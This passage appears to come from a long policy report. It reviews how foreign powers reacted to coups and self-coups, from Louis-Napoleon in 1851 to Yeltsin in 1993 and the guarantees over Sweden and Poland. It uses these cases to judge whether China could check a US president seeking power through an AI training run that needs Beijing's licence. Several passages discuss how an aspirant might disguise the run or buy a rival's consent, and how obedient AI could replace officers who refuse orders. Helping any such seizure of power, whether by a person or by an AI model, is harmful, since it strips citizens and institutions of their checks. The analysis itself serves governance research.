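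Much less is known about how foreign governments respond to self-coups. They may well respond less than they do to ordinary coups, because they do not have to decide whether to deal with a new leader. The same man is still in office and his ambassadors are still at their posts, so a government that does nothing has in effect accepted him. If Beijing held a veto, doing nothing would have the opposite effect, because the licence would go unsigned and the run could not start. That advantage would shrink if Beijing came to sign routinely.

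### How often great powers take sides

Great powers often try to influence who governs another country, rather than only reacting to a change of power. *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin 2016) counts attempts by the United States and by the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in another country's election. It finds that they intervened in one of every nine competitive national elections for the executive between 1946 and 2000, the United States 81 times and Moscow 36 times. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the dataset to 2014 and adds cases the first version missed, which increases the number of interventions by 37.4%.

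These interventions aim to help a preferred side win. Sending money to a friendly party abroad does not defend that country's constitution, and may damage it. The figures show that Washington and Moscow have been willing to interfere for an outcome they prefer, as the calculations about Beijing's gains and losses would predict. Both held back in eight of every nine elections, though some of those elections may have offered nothing worth intervening for. China does not appear as an intervener because Levin counts only the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia as great powers, according to a review of his book published by the LSE.

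A list of interventions can't show why a power stayed out elsewhere. Bubeck and Marinov (2019), in *Actors, Policies, Strategies*, instead start with a representative sample of about 10% of all elections since the Second World War, then add the powers and organisations that might have intervened in each. In related work, they distinguish intervention on behalf of a candidate from intervention on behalf of a fair process. A similar dataset for coups would be very useful here because it would include coups that a great power could have obstructed but chose not to.

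American attempts to overthrow foreign governments show motives more clearly. *Covert Regime Change*, by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, draws on archival research to compile a dataset of every American attempt during the Cold War. The dataset contains 64 covert cases between 1947 and 1989, according to War on the Rocks (2019). The United States was ten times more likely to try covert than overt regime change.

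O'Rourke groups the operations by their security aims, according to a summary from the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Some were meant to overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance. Others were meant to stop a state from becoming a threat, for instance if it might join a rival alliance, and a third group was meant to keep a weaker state subordinate. None of these aims depends on whether the target government came to power legally. In Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, the United States worked against governments that had a better claim to legality than their replacements.

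In a passage quoted by the Mises Institute, O'Rourke writes that 39 of the 64 covert attempts failed to replace their targets, and that the American role in most of the failures did not stay secret. The operations also worsened relations with the target state. Refusing to sign would be far easier, because it needs no rebels, weapons or sympathetic officers. Beijing's low chance of carrying out a coup in Washington is therefore weak evidence about its chance of stopping one by withholding a signature. But O'Rourke's evidence on secrecy is still somewhat relevant, because if Beijing privately tried to use its veto to choose between American factions, it could not count on keeping this quiet.

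Taken with the research on reactions, these counts suggest that how much a government stands to lose by acting makes a large difference. Governments have protested against coups on principle, but the operations on which they spent money and lost agents and reputation served their own security. A refusal falls somewhere in between, since it takes no effort but may mean giving up a concession.

### Whether autocracies help other autocrats

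The evidence that autocracies support each other out of solidarity is weak, so China might not welcome a dictator in Washington simply because he was a dictator. Lucan Way, in *The Authoritarian Threat* (2016), finds that authoritarian powers care less about spreading authoritarian rule than about their own narrower economic and geopolitical interests. Their interventions can have contradictory effects, sometimes even increasing political competition in the target country. Democratic Audit's *Dictators don’t necessarily favour cooperation with other authoritarian regimes over democracies* (2015) adds that autocracies will let others undermine a fellow autocrat when it suits them.

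However, IFES, an organisation that supports elections, points to a growing body of research on how autocrats collaborate to keep one another's regimes stable and make democratisation less likely. Existing ties may explain much of their choice of which regimes to help. Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz (2016) found that authoritarian regimes with closer links to other autocracies survived longer. They also found that such links explain a significant part of the variation in Saudi Arabia's support for other autocratic rulers after the Arab Spring protests.

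These findings are compatible, since a government can help an autocrat because he is a useful partner. An American usurper would start without such a relationship with China. The United States would have large trade ties with China, but also alliances and weapons directed against it. China has no general reason to reward him for abolishing elections, though it might value the end of American support for democracy movements abroad. Even if autocracies don't usually support a seizure of power for being authoritarian, these findings don't suggest that they would oppose one for being illegal.

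Democracies are not reliably more principled than other states when their interests are at stake, as Obama's choice over Egypt illustrates. The United States' commitment to democracy would therefore be a poor guide to whether it would try to block a Chinese general secretary who was about to arrest the Central Committee.

### How Americans judge foreign interference

If Beijing refused, the president could denounce China on television for sabotaging American defence. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks have studied how Americans respond to foreign interference in elections. In March and April 2018 they surveyed 2,948 American adults who resembled the general population in age, gender, race and location. Each participant read an imaginary account of the 2024 presidential election in which China, Turkey or Pakistan either stayed out or interfered to a greater or lesser extent. The researchers randomly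 assigned participants to one of four versions, so differences between the groups' answers should reflect the interference itself.

According to the extract on Election Law Blog, 5% of participants disapproved of the foreign country's behaviour when it stayed out of the election. Disapproval was about 40% when it endorsed a candidate, and higher still when it interfered more seriously.

The average hides a division between the parties. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Tomz and Weeks report that even modest interference polarised Americans. People were more likely to condemn it, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the foreign power sided with the opposition than when it helped their own party. With two parties of equal size, for example, an average of 40% could mean that 60% of one party disapproved and only 20% of the other. (That split is invented.)

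A president who denounced a Chinese refusal could therefore expect to rally his own supporters, who would see Beijing as siding with his opponents. Many of his opponents might be relieved. This helps him less if he needs the whole country behind him, but he may need only enough supporters to keep the army and the courts from acting. He could also accuse China of attacking the country's defences, which might persuade voters from both parties in a way that an election endorsement would not. If the purpose of the run was secret, the public would hear little to contradict him.

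Americans in the experiments rejected military retaliation, which should reassure Beijing that a refusal would probably not lead the public to demand war. But a hypothetical election is a much milder provocation than the loss of a military programme, and a president who controls the intelligence could describe the refusal in more alarming terms than the researchers did.

Public anger at foreign interference could also hurt the aspirant, though perhaps not much, if people discovered that he had paid Beijing to sign. In *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help*, a post presented by the University at Buffalo, Tomz and Weeks suggest that polarisation may make Americans unusually tolerant of candidates who seek foreign help, and they call for similar research in other democracies. If a president's supporters would forgive him for a deal with Beijing, the threat of exposure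 would deter him less. Officers and engineers might be less forgiving than voters, but these surveys did not study them separately.

Tomz and Weeks studied only Americans, so their results cannot show how Chinese citizens would react to an American veto. A general secretary would have more control than an American president over what people heard about it. He could present the veto as another American attempt to hold China back, and few members of the Central Committee would want to defend the Americans in public, even if the veto had saved them from arrest.

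### Weak targets and nuclear rivals

Most of the countries in the coup datasets were far weaker than the powers that reacted to their coups. Many relied on foreign aid, so donors could threaten a new ruler's ability to pay his soldiers. Neither China nor the United States depends on the other in this way. They trade heavily, but either would hurt itself by cutting that trade. Estimates from poor countries of how much foreign disapproval shortens a coup leader's rule are therefore probably too high for a superpower.

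A veto might make up some of the difference by giving the rival control over something the aspirant cannot quickly replace. But donors can adjust aid month by month and restore it once a leader holds elections. Donors also know that a coup has already taken place, whereas Beijing would have to decide from an application that described the run as a routine upgrade.

Nuclear weapons also make obstructing a coup riskier. Outsiders who obstructed one in a small country risked losing an embassy or a contract, but a rival that did so in a nuclear state might end up facing a hostile leader who could destroy it. The rival might prefer to stay on good terms with whoever seemed likely to win. The United States did support resistance movements in the Soviet Union and communist China during the early Cold War, but neither government fell.

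No dataset contains a self-coup in the United States, and the closest cases are too few for statistical analysis. They include the Soviet leadership's crises during the Cold War and Boris Yeltsin's dissolution of the Russian parliament in 1993, when the leader of a nuclear power violated the constitution while Western governments decided whether to back him.

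## How great powers have reacted to coups in rival states

There are enough telegrams, phone records and parliamentary speeches from four seizures or attempted seizures of power to show what a rival's leaders knew at the time and why they acted as they did: Louis-Napoleon's self-coup in France in 1851, Lenin's rise to power in Russia in 1917, the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, and Boris Yeltsin's dissolution of the Russian parliament in 1993. In each case the outside power was a rival, or had been one until recently, and had no formal right to intervene, unlike the treaty guarantors of Sweden, Poland and Cyprus. Guatemala's failed self-coup of 1993 is a useful contrast because the foreign pressure came from countries on which Guatemala depended.

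These cases cannot show how often a rival would block a power grab. They are famous, and they were chosen because the outside powers reacted so differently. If, hypothetically, rivals ignored 90 of every 100 coups, helped eight and opposed two, anyone looking for instructive contrasts would still choose from the ten that drew a reaction, partly because governments that ignore a coup leave few records. The two Moscow cases also involve the same country and some of the same people, so they are hardly independent. China was not the outside power in any of the cases.

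### Britain and Louis-Napoleon, 1851

French voters elected Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I, as president in 1848. The constitution barred him from a second consecutive term, and the National Assembly had failed to lift the ban, so he faced much the same deadline as the president in the opening case. On 2 December 1851 he dissolved the Assembly and sent police to arrest leading opponents.

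Louis-Napoleon's quarrel with the French Assembly had been public for months, and the British had mixed feelings about it. Businessmen blamed French unrest for poor trade that year and thought a forceful leader might restore calm. The British government feared French radicals but did not want another Napoleonic empire.

The British cabinet told Lord Normanby, its ambassador in Paris, to stay out of French internal affairs. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, reportedly told the French ambassador in London that he approved of the coup. Queen Victoria asked for an explanation and got no answer. The prime minister, Lord John Russell, later told Parliament that the lack of a reply had greatly surprised him, in a speech that Dickens Journals Online reproduces. On 17 December Russell received copies of new despatches between Palmerston and Normanby. Palmerston had sent Normanby instructions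 without telling his colleagues, and Russell dismissed him.

People disagreed at the time about how much the coup had to do with Palmerston's dismissal. *Lord Palmerston*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, describes the coup as the trigger but traces the deeper cause to his habit of acting alone, which the Queen had complained about in August 1850. The *Leader*, a weekly in the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, passed on several other explanations, including a rumour, for which its report gave no proof, that French police had seized letters involving Normanby or the British government when they arrested two generals on the night of the coup.

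For about two weeks, Britain had two policies toward the coup, approval and neutrality, and neither defended the French constitution. Palmerston lost his post mainly for acting without his colleagues' knowledge. The British soon saw both outcomes they had imagined. Louis-Napoleon made himself emperor within a year, and fear of a French invasion led Britain to revive its militia. By 1854 he was Britain's ally in a war against Russia.

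If Louis-Napoleon had needed a British signature, the cabinet's instruction to stay out of French affairs would not have settled whether to sign, because signing and refusing would both have affected the outcome. Palmerston's conduct also raises the question of who in the rival government has the authority to sign, since one minister who liked the usurper could commit the government before anyone else had discussed it.

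### Germany and the Bolsheviks, 1917–18

Germany was at war with Russia in 1917 and stood to gain from its collapse. A revolution overthrew the tsar in March, but the Provisional Government that replaced him kept fighting. Vladimir Lenin, who led the Bolshevik party from exile in Zurich, wanted immediate peace. According to the Swiss National Museum's *By train to the revolution* (2017), the German government hoped that the revolutionaries would take Russia out of the war. The Independent's *A History of the First World War in 100 Moments* says that Germany's foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, wanted "the highest possible amount of chaos" in Russia.

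Germany helped Lenin with very little effort. According to the communiqué that Lenin and his companions gave to a Swedish newspaper, Britain refused to let anti-war exiles travel through its territory. The group therefore tried to go through Germany, and Fritz Platten, a Swiss socialist, negotiated the terms. Lenin left Zurich with about 30 others on 9 April, and the Germans let the train cross their country.

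Historians have argued ever since about whose idea it was for Lenin to return to Russia through Germany in 1917. Watt (1958), in *From the Finland Station*, reports that Werner Hahlweg concluded from the German diplomatic archives that Lenin was the driving force, rather than the German generals whom Winston Churchill blamed. Dissent's *A Point of History* notes that General Ludendorff's much-quoted remark about "sending Lenin to Russia" was vague and made after the event, so it does not prove that the travellers conspired with Germany. *New Documents on Lenin's Departure from Switzerland, 1917* remarks that writers kept drawing the same contradictory conclusions even after the archives opened.

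The Germans were pleased with the result. A telegram of 21 April reported that Lenin's entry into Russia had been a success and, according to DW, that he was working as Germany wished. DW describes the telegram as a message from the army command to the Foreign Office, while The Berliner's *A sealed train in Berlin* names a Foreign Office representative as the sender. Both could be right, since the Foreign Office kept a representative at army headquarters. Germany's satisfaction does not show that Lenin was a German agent. He wanted peace for his own reasons, and German officials knew that from his public statements.

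In July 1917 Russia's justice minister authorised a press release accusing the Bolshevik leaders of treason and alleging that Germany had sent Lenin back to Russia to campaign for a separate peace. Lenin went into hiding, but his party overthrew the Provisional Government four months later, so the accusation at most delayed him.

Germany then bargained with the Bolsheviks, whom it had helped. They agreed to an armistice in December and spent the winter trying to avoid a harsh peace. In February 1918 the German army advanced again, and on 3 March Lenin's government signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, giving up Russia's claims to Poland, Ukraine, Finland and much of the Baltic coast. Germany could move troops to the western front, although it had to leave many behind to hold the territory it had won.

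These gains lasted eight months. While the treaty was in force, Soviet diplomats in Berlin helped German revolutionaries, and Germany expelled them a few days before the war ended. On 11 November Germany signed an armistice with its western enemies, and two days later the Soviet government annulled the treaty. Lenin had kept his side of the treaty only while German armies could enforce it, much as Powell's and Fearon's theories of commitment would predict.

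Germany's help for Lenin is the clearest case of a rival choosing turmoil, and also the most extreme. Germany had millions of men fighting on two fronts, faced no nuclear weapons, and benefited directly from every month of Russian weakness. In peacetime, China and the United States would gain less from each other's turmoil and risk far more. Lenin was also an outsider, not a president breaking the limits on his office. But German leaders helped him because he suited their foreign policy, and they gave little thought to how Russia would be governed.

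### The United States and the Moscow coup, August 1991

The United States was warned in advance of the coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev. In June 1991 the mayor of Moscow, Gavriil Popov, told the American embassy that the head of the KGB, the defence minister, the prime minister and the chairman of parliament were plotting to take power. He wanted the Americans to tell Boris Yeltsin, the newly elected president of the Russian republic, who was visiting Washington. Ambassador Jack Matlock recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that he sent the message, including all four names, to President George H. W. Bush and his secretary of state.

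Twenty years later, Gorbachev said that Bush had phoned to warn him and had identified Popov as his source (Emirates 24/7, 2011). The head of the KGB was one of the men Popov had named, so if the KGB was listening, the call exposed the informant to the plotters. The warning achieved little, as all four men were still in office in August.

In a secret report in May 1991, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1995), the CIA judged that Gorbachev's domination of Soviet politics was over. It also expected a coup to fail, because the plotters were waiting so long that they could no longer count on loyal forces. American officials kept supporting Gorbachev partly because they saw no safe alternative. Robert Blackwell, an intelligence officer, recalled in The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* that people in the administration feared that undermining him would lead to a successful coup rather than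 bring Yeltsin to power.

On 19 August 1991, the plotters held Gorbachev at his villa in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. That morning, Bush (1991), in *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters in Kennebunkport, Maine*, called the takeover "extra-constitutional" and said that coups can fail. He put economic aid on hold but said that arms treaties would stand. He thought that Gennady Yanayev, the plotters' nominal leader, might have some commitment to reform. Asked what he could do to affect events, he said there was very little beyond restating American principles with the European allies.

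A few minutes earlier, Bush had spoken by telephone with Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor. The German record of the call, *The Chancellor's Telephone Conversation with President George Bush* (1991), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, lists the demands Kohl wanted every Western government to make. The first three were that the Soviet Union keep its treaties, that disarmament continue, and that further aid depend on human rights and democratisation. Only the last two concerned Gorbachev. Bush said he fully agreed. The order may not reflect Kohl's priorities, since the list was made in a hurry, but Western leaders were plainly thinking about their own security from the first hours.

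By evening Bush had become firmer. *Statement on the Attempted Coup in the Soviet Union* (Bush, 1991) condemned the "unconstitutional resort to force" and backed Yeltsin's call to restore Gorbachev. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported that the United States would not recognise the new regime. Bush may have held back in the morning because he knew too little or because he might soon have to deal with the plotters, and it is hard to separate the two motives. But he condemned them while they still controlled the capital, which a government interested only in backing the winner would not have done. He also left room for future relations by disclaiming any interest in a new cold war in the evening statement.

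Washington may have done more in secret. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly* that the National Security Agency was intercepting conversations between the KGB chief and the defence minister on a supposedly secure line. According to The Independent's summary, Bush ordered officials to pass the information to Yeltsin, although the agency objected strongly to revealing what it could decrypt. Hersh's account should count as unconfirmed.

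In the White House's *Telcon with President Boris Yeltsin of the Russian Republic, USSR* (1991), a declassified record of a call on 21 August, Bush asks Yeltsin for suggestions. Yeltsin replies that apart from publicity, moral support and statements, he can think of nothing, "technical or any other way", that would help. That answer would be surprising if he was receiving intercepts, as Hersh claims. But Yeltsin also says he cannot discuss some of his plans over that telephone, and he would have had good reason not to mention secret intelligence on it, so the call does not settle whether Hersh is right.

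If Hersh was right, intelligence was the most valuable help the United States gave, and Bush accepted a real loss to provide it. A rival could likewise share intelligence with Congress or an American army command that was resisting a president, whether or not the rival had a veto over chips.

Soviet soldiers and citizens were mainly responsible for stopping the August 1991 coup. Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, lists the international response among the kinds of resistance that surprised the plotters, but considers the army decisive because key units disobeyed orders and sided with the democrats. Hanyok, in *Night of the Living Coup*, a National Security Agency history note, writes that several commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament because they would not fire on their own citizens. Foreign statements that encourage wavering officers would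 help little if obedient AI had replaced those officers.

The coup attempt also raised fears abroad about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On the first morning, Bush told reporters that he did not imagine anything had changed. Senator Sam Nunn raised the matter with Gorbachev in Moscow on 2 September and came away unconvinced, according to the National Security Archive (2021). The coup failed, as Washington wanted, but it also ruined Gorbachev's authority. The Soviet Union broke up in December, although Bush had gone to Kyiv on 1 August to urge the republics to accept Gorbachev's plan for holding it together.

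### The United States and Yeltsin, 1993

Two years later, Yeltsin himself broke the constitution. The Russian parliament had been blocking his economic reforms, and on 21 September 1993 he signed Decree 1400, which dissolved the parliament and called elections for December. The chairman of the Constitutional Court declared the decree unconstitutional.

Washington was told of the plan in advance. Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador, recalled that Yeltsin had sent his foreign minister to tell four key Western ambassadors, according to the National Security Archive (2023), which published the American documents. Yeltsin evidently thought their reaction mattered.

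President Bill Clinton telephoned Boris Yeltsin within hours of Yeltsin's televised speech. According to the White House's *Telcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russian Federation* (1993), Clinton asked early in the call whether the army and security services were on Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin said they were and promised there would be no bloodshed. Clinton mentioned that the Senate was about to act on a $2.5 billion aid package and asked him to confirm publicly that the elections would be free and fair. Clinton also asked about reports that Yeltsin's opponents could not reach the press, and Yeltsin denied having forbidden anything.

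Clinton did not fully believe Yeltsin. Less than half an hour later, he told Kohl that Yeltsin might have cut off parliament's access to television (White House, *Telcon with Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany on September 21, 1993*, 1993). Kohl admitted that nobody in Germany could see every detail, but he trusted Yeltsin more than anyone else involved and was sure that things would be "much worse" without him. Clinton wanted a statement out by six o'clock for the evening news. In *Statement on the Situation in Russia* (1993), he described the dissolution of parliament as ultimately consistent with democratic reform and said of Yeltsin, "I support him fully."

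The standoff ended on 4 October, when Yeltsin ordered tanks to shell the parliament building after armed supporters of parliament had attacked first. Estimates of the dead run into the hundreds. The White House's *Telcon with President Boris Yeltsin of Russian Federation* (1993) records a call the next day in which Clinton congratulated Yeltsin on how he had handled the standoff. Clinton asked about the election timetable, the banned newspapers and the leaders in prison, but not about civilian deaths. His national security adviser then told him in a memo that Yeltsin had never answered the question about newspapers, because the interpreter had mistranslated a reply about elections. Clinton wrote on the memo that it had not been the time to raise the matter. Later that month his secretary of state told Yeltsin that Clinton admired his "superb handling of the crisis".

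Some American officials saw the danger, but their warnings did not change US policy. James Collins, the second-ranking diplomat in Moscow, called Yeltsin's new constitution "half-baked" and warned that it gave the president too much power. Some of Clinton's advisers had urged him to support principles and process over one man. In March 1994, an officer who oversaw the embassy's reporting on Russian politics sent a formal dissent, which the National Security Archive has also published.

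Washington had more leverage over Yeltsin than over the plotters of 1991, who had not asked for its approval. Clinton could have delayed the aid or withheld his endorsement, though this might not have stopped the dissolution of parliament. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, had told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that March that American influence over events in Russia was marginal. Clinton instead used the aid bill to ask for assurances, and Yeltsin kept only some of his promises. The elections took place, but six or seven political organisations could not take part, and a nationalist party came first with 23% of the vote.

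American motives are fairly clear from the rest of the correspondence. In the previous months Yeltsin had agreed to pull troops out of Poland and the Baltic states, sell uranium from dismantled warheads to the United States and work on returning Soviet nuclear weapons from Ukraine. Savranskaya, who analyses the documents for the National Security Archive, concludes that Clinton's officials doubted any other leader, even a democratically elected one, would be as cooperative. Pickering gave a different reason when he told Washington it had no choice. He thought that if Yeltsin had not acted, the communists might well have tried to return to power, with more bloodshed and a long civil conflict.

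Yeltsin had spent the year giving Washington things it wanted, so he did not need to offer anything more for American consent in September. If a rival power held a veto, someone planning a power grab could build up the same goodwill long before asking for the rival's signature, and there would be no suspicious last-minute offer to discover.

### Guatemala, 1993

Four months before Yeltsin's decree, President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala tried something similar and failed. On 25 May he suspended the constitution, closed Congress and the Supreme Court, and announced that he would rule by decree. The police tried to seize the human rights prosecutor. The Los Angeles Times' *Sudden Regression in Guatemala* noted with approval that Clinton called the measures illegitimate and told Serrano to reverse them.

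Foreign governments then took advantage of Guatemala's dependence on aid and trade. The United States cut off economic aid within four days and threatened the country's preferential access to the American market, according to the Center for Global Development. The European Community suspended aid a day later, and Japan soon followed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemalans and US Put Pressure On President to Restore Democracy* reported that exports to the United States had totaled about $200 million the year before, and that business groups estimated losing the trade preferences could destroy some 100,000 jobs.

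The army supported Serrano at first but removed him on 1 June, once anger at home and abroad had become overwhelming and serious sanctions looked likely (Los Angeles Times, 1993). His vice-president, Gustavo Espina, then tried to take over with the defence minister's backing. Protesters came out again, and the United States renewed its threat of trade sanctions. Two days later Espina and the army gave way, and the human rights ombudsman became president.

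Guatemalans deserve much of the credit. The electoral tribunal refused to organise Serrano's proposed vote on a constitutional assembly, and journalists handed out banned newspapers to commuters, according to another Los Angeles Times report (1993). Envío explains that the army, business and the political parties finally deposed him, and that an alliance including business and unions worked against Espina. The Christian Science Monitor's *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala* argues that foreign condemnation, backed by the threat of sanctions, strengthened Serrano's opponents and turned the army against him. That seems right for the business groups, which had much to lose and at first showed little sign of confronting Serrano. It is harder to say how far the generals would have gone without foreign pressure.

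The pressure worked by threatening financial losses for people who could remove the president. A Chinese refusal to license a training run would not threaten 100,000 American jobs, and robot soldiers have no financial stake in exports. The United States, Europe and Japan were also Guatemala's patrons and customers rather than its rivals, much like the aid donors in the statistical studies.

### Legality or the winner's foreign policy

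The United States opposed the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev but supported Boris Yeltsin when he dissolved Russia's parliament in 1993. The change of US president from George H. W. Bush to Bill Clinton probably does not fully explain the difference, because Clinton opposed Guatemalan president Jorge Serrano when he dissolved his country's congress that same year.

| What might explain American policy | Moscow 1991 | Moscow 1993 | Guatemala 1993 |
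|---|---|---|---|
| Defending the constitution | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Supporting the leader already in office | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Supporting whoever has the army | Does not fit, since Bush condemned plotters who commanded it | Fits | Does not fit at first |
| Supporting whoever will have the friendlier foreign policy | Fits | Fits | Predicts little |

No simple rule explains all three cases, but the foreign-policy explanation comes closest. It accounts for both Moscow decisions and does not apply to Guatemala, where neither Serrano nor his opponents threatened American security. Governments would then decide based on legality when they have little else at stake. The statistical studies of foreign reactions to coups also suggest this.

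Clinton's defenders can reply that he was supporting democracy and that Russia's constitution, a heavily amended document from the Soviet period, deserved little respect. Yeltsin had won a popular election in 1991 and a referendum on confidence in him in April 1993, and he was asking voters to choose a new parliament. The plotters of 1991 had no comparable mandate and offered no election. On this account, Bush and Clinton applied the same principle, and it favored Yeltsin both times.

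This argument has some merit. Clinton asked about elections and the press before he issued his statement, and he might have found it harder to support a president who had cancelled elections altogether. But voters had also chosen the parliament, in the relatively free elections of 1990, and it had elected Yeltsin as its chairman and given him emergency powers. Serrano was also an elected president who proposed to hold a vote, yet Clinton did not give him the benefit of the doubt. Cocor finds that American support for Yeltsin did not depend on whether he stayed within the constitution. History News Network's *Bill Clinton's friendship with Boris Yeltsin was sincere, documents show* concludes that Clinton put Russian stability and market reform ahead of democratic development.

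The officials may not have separated these motives. In their calls, Clinton and Kohl described Yeltsin as the man they trusted, and they assumed that a reformer at home would be a partner abroad. Yeltsin encouraged this by calling his opponents communists and fascists. American officials mostly heard about parliament from his side, so their preference for him also shaped what they thought they knew. Chinese officials judging an American president would have the same difficulty if most of their information came from his envoys, and unlike Clinton with Russia, they would not be hoping for a democracy.

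## What happened when foreign powers guaranteed a constitution

In Sweden, Poland and Cyprus, some foreign states had, or claimed to have, a legal right to take a side, which the outside governments in the coups of 1851, 1917, 1991 and 1993 lacked. These states were guarantors, meaning they had a treaty right or duty to uphold another state's constitution. Such guarantees are the closest historical precedent for a standing veto over a change of regime. In each country somebody eventually overthrew or replaced the constitution, and the guarantors had to decide how far they would go to enforce their right.

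### Sweden: a promise not to interfere

Sweden was an absolute monarchy until Charles XII died in 1718, near the end of a war in which the country lost most of its Baltic empire. His sister had to renounce absolute power to get the throne. When she abdicated in favor of her husband, Frederick I, in 1720, a new constitution gave sovereignty to the Riksdag, a parliament of four estates (nobles, clergy, burghers and peasants). Between its sessions, a council of 17 ran foreign policy, and the king had two votes on the council and a casting vote.

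Russia's claim to protect Sweden's constitution of 1720 grew out of a promise not to interfere with it. In article 7 of the Treaty of Nystad, which ended the war in 1721, Peter the Great promised that he would "in no wise interfere" in Sweden's private affairs or its form of government. He also promised to try to prevent any disturbance if he had "timely notice" of it. *After Poltava* (Munch-Petersen, 1997) explains that the Swedes themselves had insisted on the article. Peter was sheltering a rival claimant to their throne, Charles-Frederick of Holstein-Gottorp, and they wanted to keep Peter out of their politics. For decades afterwards, Russian governments read the article as giving them a right and a duty to uphold the constitution.

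Peter's motive was security. He reportedly said in 1700 that he would rather Sweden were a republic, since people thought republics less dangerous to their neighbours than monarchies. A king who needed the Riksdag's consent was less likely to try to win back the lost provinces. The same reasoning would lead Washington to prefer a Chinese leader whom the Party can still remove.

A first test came in 1723, when Frederick I tried to recover some of the crown's powers. Russia and the Riksdag, for once, both wanted to stop him. Peter's minister in Stockholm bribed members of the Riksdag liberally, and the Russian fleet paraded in the Baltic. The king failed, and the Riksdag kept its powers. Munch-Petersen attributes this mainly to Swedish politics, because the defenders of the constitution and the supporters of Charles-Frederick had joined forces against the king. The fleet frightened some Swedes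 and turned others against Russia. Peter also asked the four estates to sign a formal agreement making him guarantor of the constitution. They did not, but Sweden entered a defensive alliance with Russia the next year.

### Gustav III's self-coup of 1772

By the time Gustav III became king of Sweden in 1771, Prussia and Denmark had joined Russia in guaranteeing the country's constitution. According to *Gustav III*, a biographical article, his uncle, Frederick the Great of Prussia, told him this in person when Gustav was on his way home from Paris. The French government had just promised Gustav that it would pay its overdue subsidies to Sweden at 1.5 million livres a year. According to the University of Oxford's *Enlightening the king*, France had been paying one of the parties in the Riksdag since the 1730s, but in the 1760s it began trying to restore royal absolutism instead. France sent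 one of its best diplomats, the Comte de Vergennes, to Stockholm to help.

On 19 August 1772 Gustav seized power and broke the authority of the estates. Roberts (1964), in *Great Britain and the Swedish Revolution, 1772–73*, calls the coup bloodless and says that almost all Swedes outside professional politics applauded. Lord Suffolk, the British minister responsible for northern Europe, had warned the Caps, the party friendly to Britain and Russia, and thought they had brought the coup on themselves by ignoring him.

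No guarantor invaded. According to Oakley's history of the Baltic, Russia and Prussia were busy with the first partition of Poland, and Russia had failed to end its war with the Ottoman Empire. Denmark could not act alone and accepted Gustav's assurances that he meant it no harm. A Swedish history digitised by Project Runeberg says Denmark and Prussia held back because Catherine the Great hinted that they should. *To Rescue the King of France* (Anusik and Bartosiewicz, 2021) credits France instead and calls Vergennes a co-founder of the coup. France signed a secret three-year subsidy treaty with Gustav in February 1773.

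Both explanations can be true. Roberts writes that Europe twice seemed headed for a general war in the nine months after the coup. The other powers evidently thought that Russia might attack and that France might then fight. But Catherine could hardly risk a second front, and France only had to deter her until the danger passed.

The notes to Roberts's article show that the guarantors waited for one another. Russia pressed Denmark to join it in a declaration against the coup, but the Danish minister said he first had to find out what Britain would do. Britain had made the Swedish constitution central to its own policy, but Suffolk strongly opposed a declaration, and George III saw no reason to join one when no alliance bound him to Russia. Catherine's foreign minister was slow to act, so Russia delivered its own note late, and the Prussian envoy supported it only verbally. A rival whose signature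 is required could refuse to sign without waiting for partners.

Catherine did not restore the old constitution even after Russia made peace with the Ottomans in 1774. By then Gustav had ruled for two years and had French money behind him. Removing an established and popular king would have taken much more effort than stopping him in his first weeks. He also made himself tolerable to her by joining, in 1780, the league of neutral states she organised to protect shipping during the American War of Independence.

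In June 1788, while Russia was fighting the Ottomans again, Gustav provoked a border incident and went to war with Russia. Some of his officers mutinied because he had not obtained the Riksdag's consent, according to *Absolutystyczny zamach stanu w Sztokholmie w 1789 r*. Denmark then attacked Sweden as Russia's ally. Gustav exclaimed, "I am saved," according to Project Runeberg's *A History of Sweden*. He hurried home to lead the defence, and British and Prussian diplomats stopped the Danes by November. In February 1789 he persuaded the three lower estates to extend his powers, and in May he abolished the council. The peace of 1790 left the border unchanged, and Russia lost its old claim to a say in the Swedish constitution.

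Sweden's record only partly supports Peter's view of kings. Gustav attacked Russia sixteen years after he freed himself from the Riksdag, against the wishes of many of his own officers, much as Jessica Weeks's research on unchecked rulers would lead one to expect. But the Riksdag had also attacked Russia, in 1741, when it held full power under the constitution that Russia claimed to protect. The weak crown made Sweden easier to bribe and intimidate, but it is less clear that it made Sweden peaceful.

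The foreign attack also helped the usurper it targeted. A president who lost a training run because of a Chinese refusal might hope for a similar rally of support, though he would have no invading army to cite.

### Poland: a guarantee against reform

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth elected its kings, and under the liberum veto a single deputy could break up a session of its parliament, the sejm. From 1717 the law capped the army at 24,000 men, and there was money for little more than half of them. The country's neighbours wanted to keep it that way. Kordel's *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteen-Century Alliance Treaties of the Neighbouring Countries, 1720–72* shows that Russia and Prussia promised each other in one treaty after another to preserve the "Polish freedoms". In practice a free election meant that their candidate won. Russia wanted to control Poland as a way into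 European politics, while Prussia wanted Polish land and needed a neighbour too weak to keep it. In 1724 Russia even got Sweden to agree to help preserve the Polish system.

In 1764 Russia and Prussia secretly agreed to use force if anyone tried to change Poland's political system. Four years later, with Russian troops in the country and Catherine's ambassador effectively governing it, the sejm approved a perpetual treaty whose fourth article made Russia guarantor of the Polish constitution. Kordel regards this as the formal end of Polish sovereignty, because every later plan for political change needed prior approval from St Petersburg. Of the historical arrangements, this one comes closest to requiring a foreign power's signature.

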